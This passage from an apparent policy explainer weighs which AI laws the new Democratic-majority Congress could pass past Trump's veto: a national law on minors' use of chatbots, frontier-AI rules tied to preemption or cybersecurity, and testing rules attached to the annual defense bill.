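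### What Trump might sign

The Democrats who refused the deal in June have since won the majority they were hoping for. They can start again in January, but every bill that has not become law expires with the old Congress, so the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the GUARD Act and Sanders's proposals will all need to be introduced in the new one.

Republicans still have a say in any frontier AI law, even with Democrats in the majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's approval, so Congress may learn a good deal about frontier models before it regulates them.

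Trump has already signed a law on deepfakes, and he wants any federal standard to leave state rules on children's safety in place. A national law on minors' use of chatbots therefore looks like the easiest AI bill for the new Congress to enact. A law on frontier AI would probably have to preempt state laws, which many Democrats campaigned against, or be presented as protection against cyberattacks, an argument that persuaded the White House in June.

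Congress could also attach testing rules to the annual defense bill. Safety groups tried this in 2026, when they asked Congress to use the bill to require human control over autonomous weapons. Republicans find this kind of bill hardest to abandon. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. Few voters would hear that the bill contained an AI rule.
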